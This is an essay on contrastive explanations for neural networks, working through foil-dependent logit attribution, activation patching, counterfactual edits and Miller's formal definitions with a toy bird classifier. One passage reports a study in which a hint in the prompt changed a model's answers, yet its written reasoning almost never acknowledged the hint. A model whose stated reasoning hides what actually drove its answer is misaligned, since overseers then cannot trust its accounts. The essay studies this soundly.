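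Jacovi and colleagues tested a model that reads two sentences and judges whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models are known to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. When the researchers removed the information about word overlap, the share of "entailment" relative to "neutral" changed by 0.433, but its share relative to "contradiction" changed by only 0.006. Word overlap therefore helped explain why the model predicted "entailment" rather than "neutral", but was almost irrelevant to why it predicted "entailment" rather than "contradiction".

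They also studied a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. Hiding names and pronouns lowered the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, and against "composer" by 0.02. An explanation of "why paralegal?" alone could fail to show that the model was using gender mainly to separate paralegals from attorneys. The method for removing concepts removes only information that a weighted sum can recover from the last layer, so a null result doesn't show that earlier layers didn't use the concept.

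Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), used the weight-shift problem to argue against explaining single logits in image classifiers. They subtract a weighted average of all the other classes rather than a single foil, with weights given by a softmax over those classes alone. For the crow photo, the average is 62% magpie and 38% emu, which gives the feathers about 0.76 and the black belly about 3.93. They proved that for many common methods this is equivalent to explaining the class's probability instead of its logit. This explains why the model chose crow rather than anything else, so the feathers get some credit because the average includes emu.

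In one of their examples, a network gave a bird picture a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. They blurred the parts that an ordinary heatmap marked as evidence against albatross. This should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they used the blended heatmap instead, it rose to 0.835. They also took pictures from a set of 200 bird species where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and kept only the parts marked as favouring that class. That class's average share against the top class rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary heatmaps and to 0.776 with blended ones.

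Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated this with their own code and got 0.461 and 0.759. They also extended the method to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They found an error in a published equation and a misreported setting, and their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals. The numerical results therefore look solid, though the heatmaps seem less reliable.

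There is also evidence that the foil can make little difference. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of a single class with explanations of a logit difference, using three kinds of language model fine-tuned to classify text. The two agreed almost perfectly for positive and negative film reviews. This is probably because, if a unit's weights for two classes average zero, one is the negative of the other, so the difference is double the fact's own contribution and gives the same ranking.

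That reason doesn't extend to the five medical professions they also studied, where the two types of explanation still matched people's choices about equally well. People who were asked which words in a biography explained "surgeon rather than physician" did mark fewer words, about 4 instead of 8, and left out shared evidence such as "medical degree". But the comparison with people used only each model's top-scoring words, as many as people had marked, and not the sizes of their scores. It therefore couldn't detect a foil that changed the sizes without changing the top few words.

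### Language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each choice is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, and its last step is again a weighted sum followed by softmax. With so many alternatives, "why this word?" is a very broad question.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods for explaining predictions usually point to the word just before the prediction, which mostly explains why the next word ends in "-ing". When Yin and Neubig applied the same methods to the difference between two words' scores, the result pointed to "dog" for "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" for "barking" rather than "walking". They also tested sentences where a grammatical rule shows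 which earlier word should matter, such as a plural subject that requires "themselves". The contrastive methods identified that word more reliably, while the ordinary ones didn't always beat random scores.

Their user study had a more modest result. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They gave 4,000 answers.

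| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Found the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient method, one word | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient method, two words contrasted | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Removing words, one word | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Removing words, two words contrasted | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrastive explanations raised the students' overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, the students did little better than chance with any of the methods. They found one of the contrastive methods much more useful than its ordinary version, but the gain in their accuracy was far smaller.

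Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the method to mistakes on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. They looked for the first wrong token in an answer and explained why the model ranked it above a better one. They accepted a token as the foil only if swapping it in put the answer back on a correct course, and they required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1. These requirements left roughly 200 of 926 failures.

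In one failure, a small model wrote a comma after the user had forbidden them. The word "commas" in the instruction barely counted against writing one, but it clearly did in a larger model of the same family. The researchers judged that scores on the input words were enough to show what went wrong in most of the cases they analysed from three of the four tests. On average, hiding about two of the top-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model making the error. Mathematical errors were harder to explain. One model wrote that 1.0175 to the power 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and scores on words can't show where a calculation went wrong. The method that Tan and colleagues used to pass credit back through the layers also doesn't keep the total constant, so their scores need not add up to the logit difference.

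As Nguyen points out, two explanations of the same token can divide up different scores, such as its logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. Only the logit changes when every class's weights shift by the same amount, because the other two scores already compare the token with all its competitors.

In language models, the exact split can go slightly further back than the last list of activations, because that list is a sum of what each earlier part of the network added. Direct logit attribution, described in *reward-lens* (2026), multiplies each part's addition by the difference between two tokens' weights. This measures each part's direct contribution but misses its effect through later parts. It can therefore disagree with patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run and observes what happens.

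### Does unequal influence satisfy Lipton's condition?

Explanations based on unequal influence keep some of what Lipton wanted. They cite causes that made a difference between the fact and the foil, they change with the foil, and they use numbers the network actually computed. Feathers don't help answer "why crow rather than magpie?", much as syphilis doesn't help answer "why Smith rather than Doe?".

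But feature by feature, it behaves more like a graded version of Lewis's test of whether a cause of the fact would also have been a cause of the foil. Suppose the photo showed a bird with some white as well, and the activations were (2, 1.5, 1). Crow would score 6 and magpie 4.5. The black belly would still get 4.5 points for favouring crow, although magpie now had evidence of its own. Likewise, when both Monash and Oxford invited Lewis, the Monash invitation still passed his test. The difference is that the sum also includes −3 for the white belly, which corresponds to Oxford's invitation, though this doesn't reduce the black belly's 4.5 points.

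This reading drops Lipton's requirement that a corresponding event be absent. A zero in the weight table doesn't establish such an absence. The black belly has a weight of 0 for emu and so seems to contribute nothing to it, but after the shift that weight is 2, and the network still gives the same probabilities for every photo. In a softmax classifier, whether a contribution is absent depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, while whether one class received more than another does not. For a single run, unequal influence therefore replaces Lipton's condition rather than satisfying it.

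## Can a second input or the training record supply the foil's history?

The crow classifier will always output "crow" for this photo with these weights, so it could have output "magpie" only if the photo had been different or training had produced different weights. Someone who wants a separate history for the rejected class can therefore look at another photo, an edited copy of the same photo, or the examples the network learned from. These options differ in what counts as a corresponding event, and they don't all answer the same question.

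### A magpie photo

Suppose the same network also processes a photo of a magpie, producing activations of (2, 0, 1.5) and logits of 2.5 for crow, 7 for magpie and 2 for emu. There are now two actual instances, and the network output "crow" for only one. The Difference Condition then works much as it does for Smith and Jones. The black-belly activation of 1.5 is a cause of "crow" for the first photo. The corresponding event would be activity in the same unit during the magpie run, but that unit stayed at 0.

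Correspondence is easier to establish here than in the medical case, where someone has to judge which infections are of the same type. The network uses the same units for every photo, so each unit's counterpart is the same unit in the other run.

The magpie photo also lets us include the missing white from Miller's answer. The white-belly unit was at 1.5 in the magpie run and at 0 in the crow run. Its activation in the magpie run is an event in the foil's case with no counterpart in the fact's case, and the condition lets us cite such an event if we accept the amendment by Lavelle, Botterill and Lock.

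A difference between two runs may still have had no effect on the output. Researchers test this with activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two similar inputs that lead to different outputs.
2. Run the network on one of them, the source, and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other, the destination, but overwrite one activation with the saved value and let the later layers compute from there.
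4. Compare the output with that of the ordinary run, then repeat for other activations.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, uses a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the first run into the second shifts the answer towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

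The table shows the result of copying activations from the magpie run into the crow run.

| Copied from the magpie run | Crow logit | Magpie logit | Crow minus magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Feathers | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Black belly | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| White belly | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Black belly and white belly | 2.5 | 7 | −4.5 |

Patching comes close to Lipton's ideal experiment, which would compare an instance with itself. The photo, the weights, and everything else up to the point of the change stay the same.

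### Two differences or one?

Lipton left open what an explanation has to include when several differences separate the fact from the foil. Here there are two, and both favour crow. Copying either belly activation eliminates crow's lead, but the network outputs "magpie" only if we copy both. So either difference alone accounts for the lead, but only both together account for the photos' different labels. Each difference is worth 4.5 points, and their effects add up to the 9 points between a lead of 4.5 and a deficit of 4.5.

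Effects always add up like this in the last layer, but often don't in earlier layers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the measured effect of one part generally includes an interaction with the rest of the network. The interaction disappears if the later steps only scale and add. Otherwise, it tends to grow with the distance between the two runs.

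Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of those 26 heads with activations from a prompt that used three different names, the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favoured the right name while the 26 were intact, but favoured the wrong name once the 26 had changed. Whether a difference favours the fact or the foil can therefore depend on which other differences are present, so we can't always sort differences into two fixed lists.

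The direction of copying matters too. Copying one head's activation from the ordinary run into the run with other names raised the logit difference by 2.575. Copying in the opposite direction lowered it by only 0.294, because that head added little when the rest of the network already had the right names. The first test is like giving Jones syphilis, and the second is like sparing Smith from it. Lipton asked whether the missing event would have had to be a cause of the foil if it had occurred. In a network, the answer can depend heavily on the choice of test.

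Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an extreme case from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time misses both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses a related problem in language models, where some parts take over when others fail. The method starts from a given set of important parts, looks for other parts that compensate when the set stops working, and then tests whether they do the repair.

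The number of differences also depends on what we treat as one unit. We could record black minus white and black plus white instead of the two belly activations, and we could still recover the original numbers. For the crow photo, both quantities are 1.5. For the magpie photo, the difference is −1.5 and the sum is still 1.5. The runs now differ in only one respect, and copying that one quantity from the magpie run into the crow run is enough to turn "crow" into "magpie", with scores of 2.5 for "crow" and 7 for "magpie". Researchers call a weighted combination of units like this a direction.

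This also affects what counts as an absence. When the black-belly unit is at 0, it's natural to say that the event didn't happen. But when black minus white goes from 1.5 to −1.5, the quantity has only changed sign, and nothing is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for activations in general. Mueller makes an exception for features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them at zero for any given input. For these features, "this feature was off" is a reasonable way to describe an absence. But they take a lot of computing power to learn, and they may no longer fit the model after further training.

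Evidence can rule out some units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a test in which a proposed variable counts as a faithful summary of part of a model if changing the variable has the same effect as changing the part. But for the crow classifier, both ways of describing the belly would pass this test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also warn that choosing a different unit doesn't reliably remove interactions and brings predictable failures of its own. So the problem of choosing types of cause remains, now as a problem of choosing units, and the network's arithmetic doesn't always settle it.

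### When the runs don't line up

Pairing each unit with itself works for the three units in the last layer. In earlier layers, an image network usually has a copy of each unit for every region of the picture, and the same region may show a wing in one photo and a head in another.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained why a network labelled a photo "Crested Auklet" rather than "Red Faced Cormorant". They took a photo that the network labelled as a cormorant and copied activations from its regions into the run on the auklet photo. The birds' parts needn't be in the same places in both photos, so they tried every region of one against every region of the other. They kept the swap that most raised the probability of the cormorant label, and repeated the search until the label changed.

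Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, found that this method could replace a bird's wing with another bird's head. Such a swap is an intervention on the network and pushes the output towards the other label, but few people would call a head the counterpart of a wing. The researchers therefore added a separate network that estimates whether two regions show the same part of the body. They didn't use the classifier's own features because training for classification often separates examples of the same part. Their explanations were 27% more consistent in matching parts than those of a competing method. However, their standard of correspondence came from outside the classifier and reflects how people divide up a bird.

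Text can cause a similar problem, because adding a sentence to a prompt shifts every later word. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studies prompts about a moral dilemma that also suggest the person describing it is in the wrong. Im, Oldfield and colleagues kept the model's written response fixed and compared the model's predictions for each next word with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small module to edit the activations halfway through the network so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other.

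They also trained a version of the module to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its predictions. It matched the activations better but did worse on the predictions. In a DeepSeek model, it closed 20.4% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, compared with 47.8% for the module trained on predictions. In a Gemma model, it could widen the gap. So an activation that closely resembles its counterpart in the other run may still not lead to the same predictions.

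Comparing two runs can also reveal a cause that the model's written reasoning leaves out. The suggestion lowered the Gemma model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%, but the researchers searched 500 responses and found only four that clearly acknowledged it.

### Which magpie photo?

Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate the parts of a model that process the person's identity, but not the parts that respond to political leaders in general, because both prompts involve one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) even says that the second prompt "essentially defines the task". Lipton's foils also work by holding shared features fixed, but "magpie" names only a class, and photos of magpies differ in many ways.

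A magpie photo with activations (1, 0, 1.5) gives logits of 0.5 for crow, 5 for magpie and 1 for emu. Now the feathers differ between the runs as well, with 2 for the crow photo and 1 for the magpie photo, and they are a cause of crow's score. If we define the event as "a feather activation of 2", it has no counterpart in the magpie run, so the feathers meet the Difference Condition. But if we copy the magpie's feather activation into the crow run, crow scores 5 and magpie scores 0.5, so crow's lead is still 4.5. The feathers would matter if the foil were emu, since this change cuts crow's lead over emu from 5 to 4.

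A note on a University of Turku blog, *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022), makes the same point about people. Suppose my friend bought a house and I didn't, and her shoes are black while mine are red. The difference in shoes doesn't explain why she bought a house and I didn't, because she would still have bought it if her shoes had been red. On this view, comparing two actual cases is useful for finding possible causes, but it explains the outcome only if the matching counterfactual is true.

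The choice of photo also changes how much credit a difference receives. A magpie photo with only a little white might produce (2, 0, 0.5), which is still classified as "magpie", by 5 to 3.5. Copying its white-belly activation into the crow run reduces crow's lead by only 1.5 points, instead of 4.5. Vandenhende and colleagues recognised that their results were sensitive to the comparison photo, and let their method choose regions from several photos of the foil class.

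In GPT-2 small, the choice of second input can determine which parts of the network seem to matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a prompt with three different names as the second input, one head that detects repetition ranked second in importance. With a prompt that only swapped the two names, that head and three similar ones would have fallen out of the top 26.

Integrated gradients has the same dependence, since it measures effects from a starting point, or baseline. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) advises choosing a baseline that gives a neutral prediction, and uses random numbers between −1 and 1. For the last layer of the crow classifier, a baseline of all zeros would be neutral, because every logit would be 0. The white belly then gets no credit, because its activation was also 0. With the first magpie photo as the baseline, the white belly gets 4.5 points. The zero baseline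 explains why the network favoured crow over magpie, while the magpie baseline explains why it did so for this photo but not for the magpie photo.

### One contrast or two?

Gijsbers argues that a question about two actual cases involves two contrasts. One is between what happened in each case and what could have happened instead. For example, Smith fell ill but might have stayed healthy, and Jones stayed healthy but might have fallen ill. The other is between Smith and Jones.

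He calls the comparison a contrast of parallels. The cases must have the same possible outcomes but different actual ones, and we must be able to explain both outcomes by applying the same generalisation to each case. For Smith and Jones, the generalisation is that people get paresis only if they have untreated syphilis. It helps to explain Smith's illness and explains why Jones stayed well.

The two photos fit this description because the network could have labelled either one "crow" or "magpie", and it gave them different labels using the same weights. Comparing them therefore answers the question "Why did this photo get 'crow' and that one 'magpie'?", which Miller calls a bi-factual question.

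Gijsbers compares "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?" with the question of why Jones rather than Smith won first prize in an essay competition. To answer the essay question, we apply the rule "whoever writes the best essay wins" only once, because one person's victory rules out the other's. A question about a single run of a classifier seems to differ from the paresis question in the same way, since the rule that the highest score wins also needs to be applied only once. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, considers only incompatible foils, on the grounds that compatible ones are very different.

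Lipton thought the two kinds of question were closer, since Jones often stands in for a healthy Smith. Patching shows how that could work for a network. It replaces an activation from the crow photo with the corresponding one from the magpie photo and tests whether the result changes. But then the explanation depends on a combination of activations, such as (2, 1.5, 1.5), that neither photo produced.

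### Editing the photo

We can make a second input, rather than find one, by changing the original until the label changes. Such an edit answers the question "How should the current input change to obtain a different output?" (*ReasonX*, 2026).

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, did this for text. They trained a language model to fill in blanks so that a passage would fit a given label. To explain an output, they blanked out the words that most influenced it, had the language model fill the blanks to fit the foil, and searched for the smallest edit that changed the output to the foil. The foil was the classifier's second most likely label.

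| Task | Edits that produced the foil | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99% | 26% |
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice | 92% | 33% |

The edited texts were about as natural as the originals, judging by how well another language model could predict their words. Different foils also need different edits. Ross and colleagues imagine a model that answers "the drawer" when asked where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. Deleting "not" would explain why it didn't answer "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" would explain why it didn't answer "in the laundry hamper".

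But one foil can have several good edits. For 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues compared their method's edits with edits written by people. Both changed the label, and they were similar in size, at 18% and 15% of the words respectively. The method changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed, and Ross and colleagues concluded that a single output may have more than one informative edit.

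The crow classifier shows why even a rule like "choose the smallest edit" may not help. Suppose we could change the belly activations directly. Raising white from 0 to 1.6 and leaving black alone puts magpie ahead, 5.7 to 5.4. Lowering black from 1.5 to 0 and raising white to 0.1 also puts magpie ahead, 4.2 to 3.9. The total change is 1.6 in both cases, but the first edit suggests that the network classified the bird as a crow because there was no white, while the second suggests that it was mostly because of the black. We would choose the first edit if we preferred to change fewer units, but to minimize straight-line distance we would change both units by the same amount.

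Image edits also have to be realistic. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that networks behave unpredictably on pictures unlike any real data, so an unrealistic edit may only be an adversarial example, a small change that fools the network. It also recommends changing one concept at a time. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, found that earlier methods scattered changes across the picture. They limited changes to a region chosen in advance, which holds the rest of the picture fixed, but somebody has to choose the region.

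The edits also depend on parts of the classifier that accuracy doesn't reveal. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) kept a network's features the same and varied only the last stage, which turns those features into labels. The edits that altered the label changed, although accuracy hardly did.

Once someone runs the network on the edited photo, the edit shows an actual difference rather than a merely possible one, because that run is as real as any other. Lipton wrote that we "find or construct a doppelganger instance" when we can't compare a case with itself. An edited photo is a constructed doppelganger, and it resembles the original far more than Jones resembles Smith.

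Lipton's actual differences, such as whether Oxford invited Lewis, constrain an explanation because the person giving it doesn't control them. Someone editing an image can create any difference they like, so the Difference Condition rules out very little until we add standards for the edit's size and realism. The edit shows only how the crow photo could have differed when the network labelled it.

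### The rejected class in training

In training, the magpie class has a real past of its own, because people labelled some photos "magpie" and the network's weights changed in response. Under the usual training method, each example changes every class's weights. For one class and one unit, the change is

step size × (1 if the label is this class, otherwise 0, minus the class's current probability) × activation

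Suppose the earlier layers are already fixed and the last layer's weights start at 0, so each class has a probability of one third. The network then takes one training step of size 2, summing the changes from three labelled photos: the crow photo, with activations (2, 1.5, 0); the first magpie photo, with (2, 0, 1.5); and an emu photo, with (1.5, 0.5, 0.5).

This produces the crow classifier's weights, except that each unit's weights are shifted by the same amount for every class, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The crow weights minus the magpie weights are twice the difference between the two photos' activations, or (0, 3, −3). So this short history is enough to account for everything the classifier does.

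Data attribution measures how much each training example contributed to an output, usually by estimating what the output would have been without that example. Here we can repeat the training with one photo missing instead of estimating.

| Photo left out of training | Crow's lead over magpie on the crow photo |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Crow | −8 |
| Magpie | 12.5 |
| Emu | 4.5 |

Without the magpie photo, crow's lead would be 8 points larger, all because of the feathers. The crow photo added 12.5 points to the lead, 8 of them through the feathers. The two feather effects cancel, so the finished network gives the feathers no weight in choosing between crow and magpie.

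If we count every event in the history of the weights, the two classes again share their causes, because the crow photo raised the crow weights and lowered the magpie weights. We can match events better by using the labels. The training record contains a photo of a black-bellied bird labeled "crow", but it does not contain the corresponding event, a photo of a black-bellied bird labeled "magpie".

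This absence affects the result. Suppose the magpie in the training photo had shown some black, with activations (2, 1.5, 1.5). The crow weights minus the magpie weights would then have been (0, 0, −3), so the black belly would not have favored either class, and the crow photo would have ended in a tie. An invitation from Oxford would likewise remove the difference in the Monash case. Of all the candidates, the training record comes closest to what Lipton had in mind, because the missing event belongs to the rejected class's own past and nobody invented it to answer the question.

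But this explains why the classifier treats a black belly as evidence for crow rather than magpie, which is a different question. That explanation applies to every photo with a black belly, so to explain this particular output we must add that this bird had one. Training also cannot explain why the crow photo got "crow" and the magpie photo got "magpie", since both outputs come from the same training.

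Edits to inputs can hint at what happened in training. Ross and colleagues looked at 902 film reviews that needed only very small edits and found that the method often changed numerical ratings. In one review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" helped flip the label to negative, although the text remained overwhelmingly positive. They concluded that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore the rest. This suggests that scores were correlated with labels in the training reviews, but confirming it would require checking those reviews.

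Attribution is much harder for real networks, which learn from many examples over many steps that also change the earlier layers. Retraining without each example would usually take too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients. Leaving out a single example can also be misleading. Removing one of a thousand similar crow photos from the training set changes almost nothing, just as taking away Suzy's rock doesn't save the bottle, even though the photos together are the reason the network associates black bellies with crows.

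## Can the difference condition be written as a formal test?

Lipton relied on people to recognise a corresponding event. A program can't do that, so researchers who want software to answer contrastive questions have to define "corresponding event". Miller's definition uses structural causal models, which describe a system as a set of variables and rules for computing some of them from others.

### Causes in a structural model

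Miller's example is a program that names small animals by looking up their features in a table.

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

The classifier outputs "unknown" for any other combination. The five features and the output are the variables. The animal in the picture lies outside the model and determines the features. Miller calls a model together with particular outside conditions a "situation". To find out what would have happened otherwise, we override a variable and let the rules recompute everything that depends on it. Activation patching works the same way. A neural network is already a model of this kind, with activations as the variables and arithmetic as the rules.

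The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause. Miller follows a simplified version that Halpern published in 2015. On this version, a setting of one or more variables is an actual cause of an event if three things are true:

1. The variables had those values, and the event happened.
2. Some other values would have prevented the event, possibly while other variables stayed at their actual values.
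3. No smaller group of these variables would have been enough.

Having six legs is an actual cause of "bee", because with any other number of legs the program would have output "unknown". Each of the other four features is also an actual cause by itself.

Sometimes only a group of variables counts as a cause. Miller adds a check that compares the program's output with a human label and fails only if both are known and they disagree. For an unlabelled picture of a spider with seven legs, the output is "unknown" and the check passes. It would still pass if we changed only the number of legs or only the label, so the two together are the cause. Miller calls any part of an actual cause a partial cause.

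### Miller's five conditions

A contrastive cause, in Miller's sense, is a pair of settings for the same variables. One setting contains their actual values, and the other contains values that would have helped to produce the foil. The pair must meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical situation, which we reach by overriding variables, the other values are a partial cause of the foil.
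4. The two settings have no value in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

Miller equates the fourth condition with Lipton's difference condition. Miller's preprint has the same five conditions, but it calls "rather than" questions "alternative", while the published version calls them "counterfactual". The preprint also calls bi-factual questions "congruent".

Suppose the program outputs "bee" and someone asks, "Why bee rather than fly?" The only combination that produces "fly" is the one in the table. Six legs, five eyes and compound eyes each help to cause "bee" but would also help to cause "fly", so they fail the fourth condition. The two remaining pairs are a stinger rather than no stinger, and four wings rather than two. If the foil were "beetle", the difference in the number of eyes would also qualify.

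Neither cited change alone would turn the bee into a fly. For example, a stingless animal with four wings is classified as "unknown". Miller offers a proof that making all the cited changes together produces the foil, and in this example they do turn the bee into a fly.

Miller separates contrastive causes from contrastive explanations, which also depend on what the questioner knows, because an explanation must tell them something they were unsure about. If a classifier labels the seven-legged spider "unknown" and someone asks why it didn't choose "spider", the answer is that the spider has seven legs rather than eight. Miller points out that this is more informative than "it has seven legs", because it also gives the number of legs "spider" would have required.

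### Trying the definition on the crow photo

Miller summarises Lipton's condition as referring to the actual history of not-Q. But his own third condition refers to a cause of the foil in a situation that never occurred, which is closer to Lewis's hypothetical history. The choice between the two histories makes little difference for the lookup table, where only one combination of features gives each label, but it matters more for activations, because many combinations of them give "magpie".

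To apply the definition to the crow classifier, we also have to specify which values each variable can take. Suppose activations can't fall below 0, and the network outputs "crow" if crow ties with another class.

Emu is an impossible foil. Its logit is the feather activation, while the average of the crow and magpie logits is twice the feather activation plus half of each belly activation. At least one of those two logits is therefore always higher than emu's, unless every activation is 0, which gives a tie. Miller says that an impossible foil has no contrastive cause, and that the answer should say the foil is impossible. That is a better answer to "why crow rather than emu?" than a list of features, because it reveals a fault in the classifier that can't be seen from the shares of the logit difference.

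The definition of an actual cause works less well for the magpie question. The missing white is an actual cause of "crow", because raising the white-belly activation from 0 to 1.6 would change the output to "magpie". The definition correctly excludes the feathers, but it also excludes the black belly, which supplies the whole 4.5-point gap. Setting the black belly to 0 produces only a tie, and crow wins ties. If magpie won ties, the black belly would be a cause. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but the underlying problem is common. Whether a variable counts as a cause depends on whether changing it would change the output, regardless of how much it contributed to the lead.

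The third condition also accepts hypothetical situations that are very different from the actual one. If the black belly is at 0 and the white belly at 0.1, magpie wins narrowly, and removing the white restores a tie, which goes to "crow". White at 0.1 is therefore a cause of "magpie" in that situation, so "the white belly was at 0 rather than 0.1" counts as a contrastive cause for the actual photo. But raising white to 0.1 on the actual photo leaves crow ahead by 6.9 to 2.7.

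Miller's theorem fails for this classifier because making the cited change doesn't produce the foil. He describes a contrastive cause informally as the minimum number of changes needed to make the foil true, but the five conditions don't require the hypothetical situation to be close to the actual one.

### "As large as possible" in a large network

The fifth condition makes no difference in the bee example, because each feature is an actual cause by itself, so no larger group could be a partial cause. In a network with thousands of activations, changing a single one rarely changes the label, so actual causes are usually groups, and the condition then requires an answer to list as much of a group as possible.

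In a simplified network, 1,001 units each favour either crow or magpie, and the label follows the majority. On one photo, all of them favour crow. Changing the label would require switching 501 units, so any 501 units together are an actual cause. If every unit favoured magpie instead, the same 501 units would be an actual cause of "magpie". An answer that names fewer units breaks the fifth condition, because a larger set would also qualify. Every acceptable answer therefore lists 501 units, and there are more than 10^299 such answers.

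The condition is meant to stop an answer from leaving out relevant differences, which is sensible with five named features. Real activations raise a further difficulty because each unit can take a continuous range of values, so even one set of units may have infinitely many settings that would have produced "magpie". Someone has to group the activations into a few meaningful variables before the definition gives a usable answer, and Miller's model takes those variables as given.

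### Two situations that both happened

Miller has a separate definition for bi-factual questions, such as why one picture got "bee" and another got "fly". The variables' actual values in the first picture must be a partial cause of its output, and their actual values in the second must be a partial cause of that picture's output. Again, each variable must have different values in the two pictures, and the set of variables must be as large as possible. For a bee and a fly, the answer is still the stinger and the number of wings, but it doesn't require a hypothetical situation.

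This version is closer to Lipton's paresis case, where Smith and Jones both have real histories. It also removes the problem with remote hypothetical situations, since the second picture determines the second set of values. Miller thinks researchers in explainable AI had neglected such questions, and mentions a study in which some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but possibly different diagnoses.

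For the crow photo and the first magpie photo, only the white belly activation meets the definition, which is 0 in one run and 1.5 in the other. The black belly activation still isn't an actual cause of "crow". If ties went to magpie, only the black belly activation would count. Either way the answer is incomplete, since patching showed that both belly activations must change to turn a clear "crow" into a clear "magpie".

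Miller also has a general version for two different models. In his example, the original program labels a picture of a five-legged bee "unknown", while a newer program that also reads human labels outputs "bee". The explanation consists of the changed rule and the human label. A user could ask a similar question when an updated network labels the same photo differently. But retraining usually changes nearly all of a network's weights, so a list of changed rules would include almost the whole network.

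### Looking for the shortest answer

In *Why this and not that?* (2025), Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues look for the shortest answer instead of the largest set of differences. They describe each case as a set of logical statements and each class as a formula that is true of its members. An answer consists of a statement about the fact's case, a contrasting statement for the foil, and a context that both share. The fact's statement and the context must together guarantee the fact and rule out the foil, while the foil's statement and the context must guarantee the foil and rule out the fact. The best answer has the smallest total length, with ties broken in favor of the longest shared context.

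This framework also handles foils that are compatible with the fact, because each side of the answer must guarantee one outcome and exclude the other. Miller assumes that the fact and the foil of a "rather than" question are incompatible, and rewrites apparent exceptions to fit that assumption.

Like Miller, Geibinger and colleagues give separate definitions for comparing two actual cases and for explaining a single one. For a single case, they found two reasonable things to minimise. Suppose a classifier outputs "pelican" for any bird with a pouch under its beak. It outputs "seagull" for a small bird with no pouch that has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird to be classified is large, with a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, but no grey wing.

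- If we look for the smallest change to the bird, the answer is that it would have been a seagull if it had been small and had no pouch.
- If we look for the shortest pair of reasons, the answer is that it would have been a seagull if it had been small, had no pouch and had a grey wing.

The grey wing is unnecessary, because this bird's body and feet already meet the requirement. It appears because it makes the answer shorter, with four feature statements instead of the five in the version with the white body and webbed feet. For someone who wants to know why this bird wasn't labelled "seagull", the smallest change is the better answer.

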